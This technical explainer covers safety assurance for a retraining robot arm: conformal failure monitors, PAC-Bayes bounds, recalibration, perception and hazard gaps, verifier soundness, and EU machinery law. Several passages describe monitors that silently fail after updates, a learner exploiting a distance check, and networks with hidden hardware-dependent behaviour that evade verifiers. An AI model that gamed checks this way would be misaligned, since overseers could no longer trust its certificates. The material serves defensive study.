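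The chain of updates also reduced the safety margin. In the ten-ball run, the smallest distance to an obstacle fell from 0.357 to 0.050 while the score rose. A learner that scores higher by passing closer to obstacles will do so whenever the check allows it. On the bench arm, faster handovers would reduce the spare stopping distance in the same way, leaving a smaller certified region for each new round of training.

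## Statistical guarantees for policies too large to verify

Scrivens's distance check leaves almost no room to learn even for a controller with 17,408 weights, and OpenVLA has 7 billion. An engineer can still treat a policy of that size as a black box, record what the robot does, and bound how often a given event happens. The bound describes the real arm, including its brakes and camera. But it allows exceptions, and it applies only to runs that resemble the recorded ones.

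### Conformal prediction with 99 runs

Conformal prediction turns recorded runs into an alarm threshold with a known error rate. Suppose a monitor on the bench arm rates, at every step, how likely the current handover is to fail. The engineer then takes four steps:

1. Run the fixed policy and keep $N$ successful runs that played no part in training the monitor. These are the calibration runs.
2. Give each run one score, here the monitor's highest rating during the run.
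3. Choose an error level $\alpha$ and sort the scores. The threshold is the $k$-th smallest score, with $k = \lceil (N+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$, where the brackets mean rounding up.
4. During the shift, raise an alarm whenever the rating exceeds the threshold.

With 99 runs and an error level of 5%, $k = 100 \times 0.95 = 95$, so the threshold is the 95th smallest score. If the next successful run comes from the same source as the 99, its score is equally likely to have any rank among the 100. It triggers an alarm only if it ranks in the top five, so the chance of a false alarm is at most 5%. This bound holds for any network and any distribution of scores.

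The "+1" matters when there are few runs. With 20 runs, the rule sets the threshold at the highest score. Without the correction, it would use the second-highest, and the chance of a false alarm could reach 2 in 21, or 9.5%. *Robot-WATCHDOG* (2026), a failure detector, omits the correction, so it treats its error level as approximate. With fewer than 19 runs, no finite threshold guarantees a false-alarm rate of at most 5%.

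The 5% is also an average over all the calibration sets the engineer might have collected. About one in twenty sets of 99 runs gives a threshold with a true false-alarm rate above 9%. *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2025) uses a stricter rule, so that the 5% limit holds with a chosen confidence for the particular set collected. For 1,000 runs and 95% confidence, the rule raises the threshold from the 951st to the 989th smallest score.

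The false-alarm rate applies to each run. An arm that makes 1,000 successful approaches a day could raise 50 false alarms a day at the 5% level. Limiting them to one a day requires at least 999 calibration runs.

"From the same source" means that the 100 runs are exchangeable, so every order of them is equally likely. Independent runs under unchanged conditions are exchangeable. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) requires calibration and test runs to come independently from the same closed loop, so both the policy and its surroundings must match. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026) warns that data from working robots are correlated over time, and that hardware wear, sensor drift and changes in operators' behaviour shift them further. Ninety-nine handovers to one colleague on a Monday morning are therefore weak evidence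 of how the robot will perform on the night shift.

### What failure detectors bound

*SAFE* (2025) applies this method to vision-language-action models. Its detector takes the policy's internal features from the last layer before the output and uses a small network with one or two layers to turn them into a failure score. The network is trained on both successful and failed runs. Conformal prediction then uses only successful runs to set a threshold that varies over the course of a run. The detector adds less than a millisecond to each decision.

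Such a detector is usually measured by AUROC, the chance that it scores a failed run higher than a successful one. Guessing gives 50%. Across four simulated set-ups, the better of *SAFE*'s two versions averaged 78% on tasks missing from its training data, against 74% for the best alternative. The researchers also collected 30 successful and 30 failed runs on each of 13 tasks with a real Franka arm, and held out three of the tasks for testing. They set the thresholds on the familiar tasks, so the formal guarantee doesn't strictly cover the held-out ones.

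*Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) bounds the probability that a new successful run triggers an alarm at any time. It gives no bound on missed failures. With the false-alarm bound set at 5%, a monitor that outputs random numbers would also satisfy the guarantee, but it would miss about 95% of failures.

The guarantee does not make an alarm 95% likely to be right. Suppose 20 of 1,000 runs fail and the detector catches 16 of them. At the 5% level, it also flags 49 of the 980 successful runs, so only about a quarter of its alarms are correct.

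An engineer can bound missed failures by calibrating on failed runs instead. With 99 failed runs, a threshold set at the fifth smallest score misses at most 5% of comparable failures. This is practical for failures such as dropped cups, but nobody can collect enough runs in which a robot crushes someone's hand.

Success labels do not record near misses, so a handover in which the gripper passes two centimetres from someone's face enters the calibration set as normal, and the threshold may rise as a result.

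An alarm can also come too late to be useful. Jadhav, Beriwala and colleagues (2026) show in *Streaming Failure Forecasting* that a test can easily hide this delay. In one simulated test suite, failed runs always lasted until the time limit, so an alarm based only on elapsed time would have caught every failure at a 10% false-alarm rate. They therefore compare scores only up to the length of the shortest successful run, where elapsed time predicts failure no better than guessing.

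### Checking recorded runs against temporal-logic rules

A monitor's score depends on what the network has learned about failure, but engineers can also judge recorded runs directly against written rules, without access to the policy. The method in *SAFE-SMART* (Sanano, An and colleagues, 2025), which a later version of the paper calls ROVER, divides this work between a regulator and a designer. The regulator writes the rules in signal temporal logic, collects 100 runs and uses a program to compute each run's robustness, the margin by which it meets or breaks a rule. The designer receives the share of runs that pass, the average margin and the worst violation, and uses them to adjust the training reward. The regulator then checks 100 new runs.

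They tried it on a simulated kart in a racing game and on a TurtleBot3, a small wheeled robot, also in simulation.

| Robot | Rule | Runs that passed before | After retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kart | Stay below 90 km/h | 30% | 83% |
| Kart | After leaving the track, return within 60 steps | 8% | 99% |
| Kart | After starting a sharp turn, don't accelerate until it levels out | 87% | 95% |
| TurtleBot3 | End a sharp turn within 50 steps | 9% | 36% |
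| TurtleBot3 | Reach the goal within 800 steps | 18% | 54% |
| TurtleBot3 | Move away from a nearby obstacle within 50 steps | 45% | 67% |

Pass rates rose for every rule, but the worst departure from the track was as bad after retraining as before, and the average violation of the acceleration rule grew from 1.56 to 2.13. The TurtleBot3 results could reflect the new reward, the extra training, or both, since Sanano and colleagues describe the first policy as under-trained and gave the second a few hundred more episodes. On a real TurtleBot3, in a smaller area and at half speed, they report a smoother path but no pass rates.

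The kart passed 99 of 100 tests, so at 95% confidence its true failure rate could be as high as about 4.7%. This bound applies only to an empty track with a fixed goal, the only conditions tested. Sanano and colleagues acknowledge that the method doesn't yet address coverage or rare events. It is better for helping a designer find which rule the robot breaks most often than for showing that the robot is safe.

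### PAC-Bayes bounds across environments

Conformal thresholds and pass rates both apply to one fixed policy. A PAC-Bayes ("probably approximately correct") bound is looser but covers every policy that training might return.

The engineer collects $N$ environments, for instance 1,000 simulated benches with different objects and people. Before using them, the engineer also fixes a probability distribution $P_0$ over the policy's weights, called the prior. Training produces another distribution $P$, and the robot draws its weights from $P$ for each run. If each run has a cost between 0 and 1, a common form of the bound is

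$$C(P) \le \hat C(P) + \sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{KL}(P \,\Vert\, P_0) + \ln(2\sqrt N/\delta)}{2N}}.$$

$\hat C$ is the average cost in the $N$ environments, and $C$ is the expected cost in new environments from the same source. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far training has moved $P$ from the prior. The inequality holds for all $P$ at once, with probability at least $1-\delta$.

With 1,000 environments and $\delta = 5\%$, the square root adds 6 percentage points if training has changed nothing. If $P$ and $P_0$ are normal distributions with the same spread $\sigma$, KL is the sum of the squared shifts in the weights, divided by $2\sigma^2$. If training shifts each of 10,000 weights by a tenth of $\sigma$, KL is 50 and the square root adds 17 points. If it shifts each of OpenVLA's 7 billion weights by only a hundredth of $\sigma$, KL is 350,000 and the bound is useless because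 it exceeds 100%. PAC-Bayes is therefore more promising for a robot that trains a small correction network on top of a frozen model, as FIND does. In *PAC-Bayes Control*, Majumdar, Farid and Sonar (2021) trained much smaller policies to minimise a PAC-Bayes bound, for tasks such as obstacle avoidance and grasping.

Because the bound holds "for all $P$ at once", a nightly training job can reuse the same 1,000 environments without invalidating it, whereas an ordinary test set becomes less reliable with repeated use. The job has to run each new version in all 1,000 environments to compute $\hat C$, so in practice they will be simulated, and the bound will then apply to new simulated environments. The prior also has to stay fixed, because last night's policy already depends on the 1,000 environments and can't serve as a new prior. KL therefore tends to grow as the policy moves away from its starting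 point.

### How an update breaks the calibration

Suppose the 99 calibration runs come from Monday's policy, but the arm now uses Tuesday's policy. If Tuesday's policy approaches faster, the arm passes through different states, and its new runs are no longer exchangeable with the calibration runs. People may also respond to the change by stepping back sooner or reaching later. *Who Moved My Distribution?* (2025) calls this an endogenous distribution shift, because the change in the controller causes it.

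Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues measured the effect in a simulation of a car and a pedestrian who moves away from it. They used conformal prediction to calculate a radius around the pedestrian's predicted path that was supposed to contain the real path in 90% of runs. After the car's policy changed, the original radius of about 0.54 contained almost none of the paths, and a radius of about 0.78 was needed. In their second simulation, with quadcopters, the old calibration caused no collisions, which the researchers attribute to the other quadcopters having been trained to avoid everyone. The harm from an outdated calibration therefore depends on how strongly others react to the robot.

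For detectors like *SAFE*, a policy update can also change what the score means, because retraining alters the features they use. Jadhav and colleagues tested this on 434 recorded runs of four vision-language-action models on real SO-101 arms. A frozen monitor's average AUROC fell from 0.62 on the task it had learned from to 0.54 on another task with a separately trained policy. The task and the weights changed together, so it is unclear how much each contributed to the drop. One model, $\pi_0$, showed no drop, but its monitor was already weak on the original task.

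If a monitor scores failures no higher than successes, moving the threshold can't repair it, because the order of the scores stays the same. The false-alarm rate may not reveal the problem. If an update lowers all the scores, the monitor raises fewer false alarms but also stops flagging failures. If alarms become rarer after an update, an engineer should check some failed runs before concluding that the policy has improved.

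Even if a policy is frozen, its calibration can stop being valid when its surroundings change. *SAFECAST* (Rajaprakash, Prajapati et al., 2026) added runs with clutter, new objects and reworded instructions to *SAFE*'s training and calibration data. On a real arm with $\pi_0$, the F1 score, averaged over a range of error levels, rose from 0.41 to 0.54. F1 combines the share of alarms that are right with the share of failures caught. However, flagging every run as a failure would have scored 0.73, because most of the test runs failed.

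### Recalibrating after an update

The cleanest remedy is to collect new calibration runs with each version before releasing it. At 50 approaches an hour and an 80% success rate, the bench arm needs about two and a half hours to record 99 successful runs. Those runs have to resemble conditions in the coming shift, though, and runs recorded in an empty cell don't. The remedy also doesn't work for a fleet whose weights change continuously, because there is never a fixed version to calibrate.

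Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues instead carry the old result over with a margin. If $q$ is the radius calculated under the old policy $\pi$, the radius for the new policy $\pi'$ is

$$r = q + \beta \, \lVert \pi' - \pi \rVert,$$

where $\lVert \pi' - \pi \rVert$ is the largest change in the robot's commands and $\beta$ limits how far a person's path can shift per unit of change. If $\beta$ is 0.5 m per m/s and the update changes commands by at most 0.2 m/s, the margin is 10 cm. In the car simulation this kept coverage at the promised 90%. It needs a safe radius to start from and a valid $\beta$, and it is hard to see how anyone would establish $\beta$ for a startled colleague.

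Another option is to limit how far the new policy may depart from the old one. If the old policy breaks a rule in 1% of cases and the new one is never more than three times as likely to choose any given action, the new one breaks it in at most 3% of the same cases. *Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) uses data from the safe old policy to choose this factor for a given risk tolerance. It enforces the limit by drawing actions from the new policy and rejecting some at random. The paper tests the method on medical question answering, active learning and molecule design. On a robot, each action affects the next state, so a factor of three per action can compound over a run.

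Adaptive conformal methods let the threshold move during operation. After each successful run, Jadhav and colleagues apply the rule

$$\text{new threshold} = \text{old threshold} + \eta\,(A - \alpha),$$

where $A$ is 1 if the run triggered a false alarm and 0 otherwise. With $\alpha = 10\%$ and a step size $\eta$ of 0.05, a false alarm raises the threshold by 0.045 and a quiet success lowers it by 0.005, so the two balance when one success in ten triggers an alarm. After $n$ successes, the average false-alarm rate lies within $21/n$ of the target, whatever happens to the policy or the surroundings.

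That guarantee is weaker than the original 5%. After 100 successes, $21/n$ is 21 percentage points, which hardly limits false alarms. After 1,000 it is 2.1 points, but false alarms can still cluster just after an update. Scores run from 0 to 1 and each false alarm raises the threshold by 0.045, so up to 23 successful runs in a row could trigger false alarms before the threshold passes every possible score. *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) notes the same limit for AdaptNC, which adapts both the scores and the threshold but still guarantees only a long-run average. In simulations by Jadhav and colleagues, the false alarm rate stayed at 8% to 9% overall but reached 19% to 37% when lighting and objects changed together.

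Restoring the ranking requires the monitor itself to learn. Jadhav and colleagues refit its last layer after every run, using only whether the run succeeded. Across the four models, this raised the AUROC after a switch from 0.54 to 0.66. In the first ten runs after a switch, when the new policy is least familiar, the refitted monitor was no better than the frozen one. These results come from replaying recorded runs. On a live robot, if an alarm stops the arm, no one can observe whether the run would have failed, so the monitor has no label to learn from.

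Prinster, Stanton and colleagues (2024) prove in *Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution* that conformal guarantees can, in theory, hold under any kind of distribution shift. They describe the general calculation as "exceedingly impractical", but derive workable versions for some shifts that a learning system itself causes.

### The real arm or a model of it

One argument for statistical evidence is that calibration runs include the robot's worn brakes, its actual camera and the way people behave around it, while a proof relies on assumptions about all of these. Calibration runs also work for a policy of any size.

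Someone who prefers a proof can reply that rare events are what matter here, and that a 5% error level is far above the bench arm's target of one dangerous failure in 50 million approaches. A proof also covers a person who does the worst thing the model allows, even if nobody did so in the calibration runs.

For serious injuries, that makes a proof the stronger evidence, and statistics are more useful for checking its assumptions. Suppose the filter's proof assumes that the camera overestimates the gap by at most 15 cm. An engineer could record the largest overestimate in each of 99 approaches. If the largest of these is 15 cm, at most 1% of comparable approaches will exceed it. No proof can establish this about the real camera, but at 1,000 approaches a day, it still leaves up to ten a day that the proof doesn't cover. Reaching the target would take a second, independent way of detecting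 people, or evidence that large errors almost never happen when someone is in the arm's path.

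## How a valid proof can still leave a robot unsafe

The proof that the bench arm stops in time depends on a braking rate, a reaction time, a measured gap and a rule that somebody chose. If one of these is wrong, the theorem is still true but doesn't describe the arm. The verification software can also contain errors, and there are some questions that no verifier can settle in every case.

### Brakes that wear out

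Suppose the arm's brakes wear until they slow it at 1.2 m/s² instead of 2 m/s². For a braking rate $b$, the stopping distance is

$$S_b(v) = 1.6\left(0.1 + \frac{v}{b}\right) + 0.1v + \frac{v^2}{2b}.$$

At 1 m/s, the gap needed for a safe stop rises from 1.31 m to about 2.01 m. The safety filter still uses the old value, so it orders the arm to stop when the gap is 1.31 m. If the person keeps walking towards the arm, the arm hits them 0.55 s later, while still moving at 0.46 m/s. Neither the policy nor the filter has changed, and every step of the proof is still correct, but its model of the robot is out of date.

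Retraining can speed up brake wear. The energy the brakes absorb in one stop grows with the square of the speed, so a retrained policy that approaches at 1.0 m/s instead of 0.7 m/s roughly doubles that energy.

A test stop in an empty cell will reveal this problem, which the success labels miss because the cups still arrive. From 1 m/s, the healthy arm takes 35 cm to stop and the worn one takes 52 cm. Comparing a machine's recorded behaviour with what its model allows is called conformance testing. It can refute the model with one stop that is clearly too long, but it can't prove the model correct however many stops are good, especially since wear will probably make the next stop slightly longer.

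The engineer can allow for brake wear by proving the rule for a range of braking rates. To cover every rate from 1.5 m/s² upwards, the arm needs 1.66 m at 1 m/s. If the brakes lose 0.01 m/s² per working day, they reach 1.5 m/s² after 50 working days, so the company knows roughly how often to inspect them.

A runtime check can then monitor the assumption itself. The controller measures the arm's deceleration each time it brakes fully and takes the arm out of service if the value approaches 1.5. However, this check would detect a brake that failed overnight only at the next hard stop, when someone's safety may depend on it. A test stop before each shift removes most of that risk, but the brake could still fail during the shift. Zhou and colleagues say that restrictions must take effect while recovery is still feasible, and that the guarantee does not cover abrupt changes beyond the assumed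 bounds.

They also describe a method by Fulton and Platzer (2019) that keeps several candidate models and eliminates those that contradict what the system observes. For the arm, the candidates could be "brakes at 2 or more", "at 1.5 or more" and "at 1.2 or more". A measurement of 1.4 would eliminate the first two. The safety guarantee holds only if an accurate model remains among the candidates, so it doesn't apply if braking can fall to 1.0.

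### What the camera has to recognise

The braking rule refers to the true gap $g$. The controller has only an estimate $\hat g$ from the network that detects people, so the rule it can actually enforce is

$$G\,\big(\hat g < S(v) \Rightarrow \text{brake}\big).$$

If the network misses someone crouching behind a box, $\hat g$ might be 3 m, the distance to the nearest person it detects, while $g$ is 30 cm. The arm keeps moving and satisfies this formula at every step.

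A proof about the transition systems of Manganaris and colleagues assumes that each state's labels are correct. For a robot with a camera, a neural network supplies some of those labels. Nobody can write a formula over pixel values that is true exactly when the image contains a person. An engineer can prove that the robot reacts to every detection, but proving that the network detects every person would require a mathematical model of how people appear in camera images.

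Published proofs about cameras each assume such a model, usually a narrow one.

| Result | Sensor model | Example of what it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| A Segway stays inside a safe region | The camera's estimate of the state is off by at most a known amount | An obstacle that the camera misses altogether |
| A taxiing aircraft stays on the runway | An image generator can draw everything the camera might see | Glare or markings that the generator never draws |
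| A classifier keeps recognising an object | Pixels change by a tiny amount, or the camera moves slightly | The same object in different light |

Cosner and colleagues (2021) produced the Segway result, which Zhou and colleagues cite as a demonstration that a safety filter can account for bounded sensing errors. The filter accepts an action only if it would be safe in every state consistent with the sensor measurement. Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021) proved the aircraft result in *Verification of Image-Based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* and measured how much of the variety in real images their generator could reproduce. The closed-loop claim is no stronger than that measurement, which is statistical.

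A better remedy for the bench arm is a sensor that doesn't have to recognise people. A pressure mat responds to any weight on the floor, and a light curtain to anything that interrupts its beams. The specification can then refer to "anything within 1.31 m" instead of "a person within 1.31 m", so it depends only on distance. However, the arm also stops for trolleys and dropped boxes. The second sensor also exposes perception errors. An engineer can log every moment when the mat registers weight and the camera network reports nobody, and look at those images first.

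### Hazards that nobody wrote down

Suppose the cup contains hot tea. When the arm brakes at 2 m/s², the tea's surface tilts to a slope of 2/9.8, or about 0.2. In a cup 8 cm wide, the tea rises 0.8 cm at the leading edge, and up to about twice that if the braking starts abruptly. A cup filled to 1 cm below the rim can therefore spill over the person's hand while the arm is obeying the braking rule.

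Braking at 1 m/s² halves the slope but makes the other hazard worse, because the arm then needs 2.36 m to stop from 1 m/s. A lid is the best solution here, but verification would not have led to it.

Falling objects are a similar case. If an emergency stop cuts power to the gripper, a 2 kg part held 1 m up lands on somebody's foot at 4.4 m/s. The arm is stationary throughout, so the run still satisfies the safety formula.

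Some people also depend on the robot to keep moving or to hold its position with force. A colleague may be lifting a heavy part with the arm, or someone unsteady on their feet may be using it to pull themselves up. If the arm goes limp, they fall. The stopping argument relies on a stopped arm being safe whatever the person does next, which is false for anyone whose weight the arm carries.

Such gaps show up as injuries and near misses in runs where every formula has a positive margin. An incident review that covers only rule violations will miss them. Before deployment, engineers can go through each skill and ask how somebody could be hurt even if the arm obeys every rule. They have to repeat this when the policy learns something new, such as carrying liquids. Limiting what the robot handles is often easier. If the fixed software permits only five objects, a team can examine the hazards of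 each one, but it can't list every hazard for a policy that picks up whatever it finds.

No proof can show that the list of hazards is complete, because the verifier checks only the formulas it receives. An incomplete list is more dangerous for a robot that learns than for one running a fixed program. If the labels reward fast deliveries and no rule covers spilling, retraining will tend to make the robot carry full cups at the speed limit.

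### When "verified" is wrong

The proofs so far have been correct, but verifiers sometimes produce incorrect ones, often because computers store numbers with limited precision. In the common 32-bit format, 16,777,216 + 1 − 16,777,216 comes out as 0, because the format cannot represent 16,777,217. Subtracting before adding the 1 gives 1. A network adds up thousands of numbers, so its output depends slightly on the order in which it adds them.

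Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, used this to produce false claims of robustness from the verifier MIPVerify. They darkened an image until MIPVerify only just declared the network robust around it. They then took the nearby image on which the network was least certain and made tiny random changes to its pixels, looking for a version that changed the network's answer. With 64 images and five ways of computing the same network, they succeeded in 82 of 320 cases. One fast method of computing convolutions accounted for 32 of the 82.

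These images lie at the edge of what the verifier accepts, so the result doesn't show how often an ordinary proof fails. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, looked for such failures using unmodified test images and disturbances of the usual size. He tested a formally verified certifier that computes in exact arithmetic and found no false certificates on three normally trained networks.

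Murray then changed the weights of one network to add a million to every neuron in the last hidden layer and subtract the effect at the output. In exact arithmetic this changes almost nothing, but in 32-bit arithmetic it makes the rounding errors about a million times larger. The network still classified 98.33% of test images correctly, and the certifier still approved 9,549 of 10,000. For 24 of those, Murray found an image within the certified distance that the network classified differently. The same change produced 370 false certificates, or 7.9%, on a network for colour photographs.

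A nightly training job is unlikely to produce such weights by accident. But if it keeps generating candidates until one passes, it selects for whatever the verifier accepts, including policies that pass only because of the verifier's errors.

Hardware also matters. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) built networks with hidden behaviour that depends on where they run. One classified 98.11% of test images correctly in 64-bit arithmetic but 0.11% in 32-bit arithmetic. On one graphics processor, another classified 0.11% correctly when it received images one at a time and 98.11% when it received ten at a time. None of the eight verifiers they tested caught all the hidden behaviour, because verifiers analyse the ideal network rather than the computation on a particular chip.

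A new graphics processor or a new version of a numerical library therefore counts as an update to the robot, even if the weights stay the same. Szász and colleagues think practical soundness will require strong assumptions about the machine, such as a fixed order of operations that the verifier follows exactly. Jia and Rinard suggest rounding weights and activations to coarse steps so that the verifier and the robot compute identical results. Murray instead calculates a bound on the rounding error and requires that much extra margin. His method takes milliseconds per input and reduces accuracy only slightly on most of his networks. He proved the theory in the theorem prover Rocq, but the program that implements the method is unverified Python.

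Checking the robot's actual code would avoid some of these differences. According to *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025), the usual file formats for neural networks hide details such as number types and numerical optimisations, but attempts to apply software verifiers to network code have had mixed results.

Programming errors also cause false proofs. Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *SoundnessBench*, trained 26 small networks with 206 planted counterexamples that ordinary searches don't find. A verifier that reports a proof for any of these cases is wrong. Two leading tools, α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT, both reported false proofs on some networks with average pooling, a layer that averages neighbouring values. On one of these networks, they "proved" every planted case. Both tools relied on the same library, which was correct only for averaging windows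 that don't overlap and gave no warning otherwise, so their agreement was not evidence that either was right. The library's developers have since fixed the error.

The 2023 version of a third tool, Marabou, reported false proofs for 90% to 100% of the planted cases on small vision transformers. Its developers suspect the link to an external solver, but the exact cause is unknown. No tool gave a false proof on the fully connected or plain convolutional networks, which is encouraging for small controllers. Kaulen and colleagues included a benchmark of this kind in the 2025 verification competition.

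### Checking the proof instead of the verifier

A modern verifier is too large to prove correct, but it can write down its reasoning for a much smaller program to check. Take the two-neuron network $y = |x|$ from the earlier proofs, with the claim that $y$ stays at or below 1.5. In the branch where $x$ is positive, a violation would have to satisfy

$$y = x, \qquad x \le 1, \qquad y \ge 1.5.$$

Adding these up gives $1.5 \le y = x \le 1$, which is impossible. The verifier records which constraints to add and with what multipliers. A checker only has to multiply and add, and to confirm that the branches cover all cases. The check doesn't depend on how the verifier found the numbers, or on whether the verifier has bugs elsewhere. *Proof-Carrying Verification for ReLU Networks via Rational Certificates* (2025) uses exact fractions, so rounding can't affect the check, and *Incremental Certificate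 Learning for Hybrid Neural Network Verification* (2025) proves that the time to check one such certificate grows only linearly with its size.

In *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification*, Desmartin, Isac and colleagues (2024) built Imarabou, a checker for Marabou's proofs, and proved its mathematical core correct. They tested it on 90 proofs about a network that steers a TurtleBot 3. Imarabou accepted all 90 but took about 106 s for each, compared with 0.05 s for the existing unverified checker. Checking all 90 would take under three hours, so a company could check every proof for a network of that size between two shifts. The paper leaves a correctness proof for the whole checker to future work.

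The number of branches is harder to control. According to *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025), the size of a proof can grow exponentially with the number of neurons. Proof checking also doesn't account for floating-point error, because the proof is about an ideal network that uses exact arithmetic.

### What theory rules out

Three results often serve as arguments that verification can't work. Each rules out less than it seems to.

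| Result | What it rules out | What it leaves possible |
|---|---|---|
| Exact verification of ReLU networks is NP-complete | A method that is fast on every network, unless P = NP | Fast proofs for many particular networks |
| Reachability for general hybrid systems is undecidable | A program that answers correctly for every system | Proofs for particular systems, and limited or approximate questions |
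| Grids grow exponentially with the number of variables | Grid methods for the full state of most robots | Small cautious models, and certificates that need no grid |

Verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete because ReLUs can imitate logic. If three inputs are each 0 or 1, then $1 - \text{ReLU}(1 - x_1 - x_2 - x_3)$ is 1 when at least one of them is 1, and 0 otherwise, which is a logical "or". For $x$ between 0 and 1, $x - \text{ReLU}(2x-1)$ is zero only at the two ends, so requiring it to be zero forces $x$ to be 0 or 1. Combining these expressions gives a network whose counterexamples are exactly the solutions of a logic puzzle. A verifier that was fast on all networks could therefore solve all such puzzles quickly, which most computer scientists think is impossible.

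The theorem concerns only the worst case, and designers can train networks that are easier to verify. The closed-loop competition showed that training can make a controller over a hundred times faster to verify without changing its size. The theorem also doesn't apply to incomplete verifiers, which may return "don't know".

A hybrid system combines continuous motion with sudden switches, as when a robot arm goes from "moving" to "braking". In the 1990s, computer scientists proved that no program can decide for every such system whether it ever reaches a given state. The proof uses a length as a counter, representing a whole number $n$ as $1/2^n$ so that halving the length adds one to the number. Two such counters are enough to imitate any computer, and no program can decide for every computation whether it stops.

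No real arm could use this trick, because it would have to keep exact lengths far smaller than an atom. *Delta-Complete Analysis for Bounded Reachability of Hybrid Systems* (Gao, Kong and colleagues, 2014) therefore allows a small numerical tolerance. If the engineer accepts that tolerance and the time is limited, an algorithm always returns either "safe" or "unsafe if the numbers shift by this tolerance". A "safe" result is reliable, though an "unsafe" one may be a false alarm. The undecidability theorem also doesn't rule out a proof of the bench arm's braking rule for unlimited time, because it only rules out a method that works for every system.

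The growth of grids is a practical limit, not a theorem about safety. The full state of a seven-joint arm is far too large for a grid, but its stopping rule needs only a gap and a speed, with worst-case values for everything else. This works as long as the arm can still do its job under those worst-case assumptions.

### The dispute over guaranteed safe AI

Some researchers want to extend this approach from single machines to powerful AI systems. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) propose that such a system should come with a world model, a safety specification and a verifier that produces a checkable certificate. The world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings. The certificate may bound the probability of harm rather than rule harm out. Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) go further in *Provably Safe Systems* and call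 proof the only path to controllable artificial general intelligence. They argue that a proof holds even for a system much cleverer than its makers, and that people can safely let an untrusted AI search for the proof because a simple program can check it.

In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Andrew Dickson (2024) argues that proofs apply to symbols and not to the physical world. He says the threats people worry about most are too complex to model, and that nobody can measure the state of the world in enough detail to apply such a model. He also thinks that a proof about a physical machine can't be supplied with it the way a certificate is supplied with software, because somebody has to keep inspecting the machine.

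Dalrymple and colleagues accept the first point, since they state explicitly that their guarantee is relative to the world model. The disagreement is about how good the model can be. The bench arm shows why supporters need not abandon the approach over Dickson's objection about measurement. The braking proof needs only a limit on the person's speed, which an engineer can check, so a bound can replace a detailed prediction.

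But the bound must still let the system do useful work. The arm can work within its bound by moving somewhat more slowly. Suppose instead that an AI system designs new molecules and the specification forbids harm to human health. Nobody has equations that separate harmful molecules from harmless ones across the whole body, and a bound cautious enough to cover that uncertainty might forbid nearly all of them. Dickson's objection is much stronger for this system than for a machine whose danger comes from mass and speed.

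His point about inspection also holds for the arm. Tegmark and Omohundro want hardware that detects tampering, which could protect the controller's code and the constants in the filter but can't keep the brake pads from wearing. Catching worn brakes requires a test stop before every shift, and the proof provides little assurance in a company that skips it. Testing one arm's brakes takes little work, but the work grows with every physical assumption in a model.

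The evidence increasingly supports the claim that AI can take over the proving. Murray developed his Rocq proofs with Claude Code and ChatGPT. He audited the definitions, axioms and main theorem statements himself, because Rocq checks whether a proof is correct but not whether the theorem matches what its author meant. If AI makes proofs easy to produce, most of the remaining work is in the model and the specification, which is where Dickson locates the problem.

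Public money has funded both large and small projects in this area. ARIA, a British government research agency, committed £59 million to Safeguarded AI, a programme that Dalrymple designed around the 2024 proposal. The British project AISEC and the European project VeriDeL helped fund Imarabou, whose 90 checked proofs concern one small navigation network and do not cover the robot's wheels or sensors. For self-improving robots, Zhou and colleagues report that formal guarantees cover "some structured updates" but not arbitrary changes to the way a robot improves itself. This is well short of a certified world model for an AI system acting freely among people, but it supports the more modest use of proof on the bench arm, where the model needs only a few numbers and somebody can measure each of them.

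## Assessing the evidence under current standards and law

A new European Union law will soon govern the decision whether to let the bench arm start tomorrow's shift with tonight's weights. *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), usually called the Machinery Regulation, applies from 20 January 2027 and replaces a 2006 directive. Some summaries, including the European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products* (2023), give 14 January, but a correction moved the date.

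### When an outside body has to examine the robot

The makers of most machines assess their own products and declare that they comply. For six categories, the Regulation requires them to involve a notified body, an independent organisation authorised to assess products. Two of these categories cover machine-learning systems with "self-evolving behaviour" that perform a safety function, one for safety components sold separately and the other for systems built into a machine. The Machinery Expert Group (2026), which advises the European Commission, calls the notified body's involvement obligatory in its draft minutes from April.

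The maker can choose between three procedures. In a type examination, the notified body examines one design, and the maker then ensures that every machine matches it. In unit verification, the body examines a single machine. Under full quality assurance, it assesses the maker's system for designing, building and testing machines. Full quality assurance seems the best fit for a network that changes every night, because the body can examine how the maker produces and checks updates. Under the other two procedures, the body examines a version that the robot may replace the next morning.

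The bench arm may not need any of them. Its policy delivers cups, while a fixed filter prevents collisions, so the part that learns doesn't perform the safety function. Industrial arms are not otherwise on the list, so the maker could assess the arm itself. That changes if the risk assessment relies on the policy, for example by allowing a weaker filter because the arm "has learned to keep its distance", or if the nightly job retrains the network that detects people. An assessor should therefore check which components the safety argument relies on, whatever the maker calls them.

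### Whether a frozen network counts as self-evolving

The Regulation doesn't define "self-evolving". Intertek (2025), which sells certification services, argues that the term covers networks whose weights stay fixed after training, because the unpredictability comes from how a network learned, whether or not it is still learning. On this reading, most safety functions that use machine learning would need assessment by a notified body.

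The broader reading, which includes frozen networks, has some support. The European Union can put a product in the strictest category when existing methods of assessing its risks are uncertain, as they are for many frozen networks. But the wording fits continued learning better. Annex III, which contains the safety requirements, refers to a machine's "learning phase" and to hazards from the "intended evolution" of its behaviour after it goes on sale, and a frozen network doesn't evolve in the ordinary sense of the word. Intertek also has a commercial interest in the broader reading.

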